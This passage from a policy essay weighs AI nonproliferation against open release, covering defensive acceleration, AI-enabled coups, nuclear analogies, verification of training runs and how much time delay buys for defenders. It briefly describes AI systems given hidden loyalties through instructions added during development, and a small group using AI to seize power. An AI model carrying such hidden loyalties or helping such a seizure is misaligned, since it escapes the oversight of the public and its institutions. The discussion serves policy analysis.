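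Kapoor and Narayanan point to software testing as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find security flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers can use them, but defenders have benefited more, because they have better access to their own systems and can fix what they find. The early internet was much less secure, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect AI to cause trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

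For biology, critics of these proposals would focus on the steps an attacker must still take after getting advice, since making a weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These checks work equally well whether the advice came from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that many systems can't be repaired quickly, and that many viruses still have no cure. On software, both sides think that a well-maintained browser can be defended but that much essential infrastructure currently can't. They disagree mainly about how soon anyone will fix the weak systems. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that there may be little time to repair even browsers.

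Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done so little to build resilience because it takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. They think the United States should get better at ordinary policymaking. Perhaps it should, but their explanation also counts against their proposal. If the government can't manage to pay for hospital security, it will have neither denial nor resilience to rely on when a dangerous model spreads.

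Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related proposal in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software, without giving a central authority control over everyone else. Air filters, for example, can be spread widely with almost no risk because they can't cause a pandemic.

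The approach is harder to apply to AI itself, because a model that finds flaws for a software maker can find the same flaws for a criminal. In such cases, the defender's advantage comes from getting the model first. Buterin seems to accept that ensuring this head start may take some central control. In a later essay, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, in case weaker rules are not enough.

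### Who watches the few holders?

The calculation with ten holders assumed that each was as trustworthy as the average member of a much larger group. They may be less trustworthy than that. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country, including a democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A leader with AI systems that could replace them would no longer face this restraint.

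Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could concentrate power. The head of a state or company could make AI systems loyal to one person, either openly or through hidden instructions added during development. A small group could also have sole use of systems with unmatched abilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design, a danger that results directly from keeping advanced AI in few hands. Power could also concentrate more slowly, as inequality grows and the public finds it harder to tell what is happening.

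In the table, raising the yearly chance for each of ten holders from 0.01% to 1% raises the total from 0.1% to 9.6%, still well below 63%. Each holder would need a yearly chance of about 9.5% to reach that figure. But the comparison treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A group that controlled the police, the army and all advanced AI might keep power indefinitely, whereas a bad cyberattack ends. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear this, and mention an "unshakable totalitarian regime" as one possible result of an AI monopoly.

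Bostrom also describes a danger of having few holders. During the Cold War, two superpowers had almost all of the world's nuclear weapons, about 70,000 at the peak. If either had been able to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, mutual fear might have driven even an ordinary leader to strike before the other side did.

A sensible reply is that a small number of holders can still be held accountable. Davidson and colleagues propose that outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties and that developers share powerful capabilities with several institutions that can restrain one another. Legislators, courts and rival companies could have access to models that a terrorist group could not. The number of holders would stay far below ten thousand, but nobody would have sole control. It would still be unclear who chooses the institutions, and smaller countries might reasonably ask why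 they were left out.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that no policy removes both the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence and the danger of concentrated power. Restricting AI could help contain a superintelligence but concentrates the market, while releasing models openly spreads power but could make one harder to control. They recommend open releases for now, with some caution, and want governments to be ready to change course.

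### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Such comparisons have become popular with officials. A congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

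One difference Gibbons examines is who makes the decision that leads to harm. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the order itself would kill people. The head of an AI company can also release a model alone, but any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Controls on a nuclear arsenal therefore concentrate on a single decision, whereas a released model gives everyone who uses it the power to do harm.

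Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to authorize a launch. No similar requirement generally applies to releasing an AI model.

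Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. In 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy, writers often use the comparison for purposes that don't require the technologies to be alike. They take from it concepts for describing rivalry between states, examples of failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals that might otherwise sound absurd. The Baruch Plan serves as both of the last two. Showing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

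This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify every policy based on that history. Hatz also chose works that make recommendations for AI and discuss a nuclear case or theory. Authors who thought the whole comparison pointless would rarely have written such a work, so the sample isn't enough to judge how useful the comparison is.

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish a secret underground test from an earthquake, but they could also serve as cover for spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the two sides never agreed on a complete ban and signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

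Daley expects the same conflict if the United States and China ever agree to declare large training runs. Records detailed enough to show that nobody is cheating might also reveal how a company trains its models. Better analysis would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system do the inspection and report only whether the site complies. Both sides would then have to trust that system, which is a difficult problem in itself.

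Daley calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear rivals sometimes accepted limits because neither could win, but a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI has much less reason to accept them. Daley's proposal also concerns the largest training runs by two governments, so it would do little about a criminal organisation with a downloaded model.

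### Buying time

People on opposite sides of this debate agree that controls mostly delay the spread of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but gives governments time to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls provide time before competitors catch up, and that the important question is how to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate the delay at a few months at most and conclude that governments should use it to build resilience.

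A delay helps only if defenders can do enough before it ends. Suppose that attackers will get a new hacking ability in six months, and that defenders fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The share still vulnerable at the end is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

If they fix only 2% a month, 89% are still vulnerable after six months, and getting down to 26% takes about five and a half years. Browser makers can probably roughly match the faster rate or beat it, but many hospitals and water companies can't. For them, a short delay has little value unless somebody also pays for staff and new equipment.

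Defenders also need the best models before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic tried to arrange this with Mythos Preview, but the June order temporarily cut off defenders along with everyone else. A control meant to give defenders time should exempt them, including those in allied countries.

If open-weight models stay six months behind closed ones, defenders get a head start of about six months with each new generation. But a hospital that needs three years to replace its equipment will face several new generations of attackers' tools before it finishes.

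Governments can start some of the slow defensive work without knowing which model will be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stockpiling protective equipment and strengthening essential infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend AI-assisted security tests to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to pay outside experts for reporting flaws. An attack on a power grid could destroy transformers that take years to replace, so operators that want spares have to order them long before an attack.
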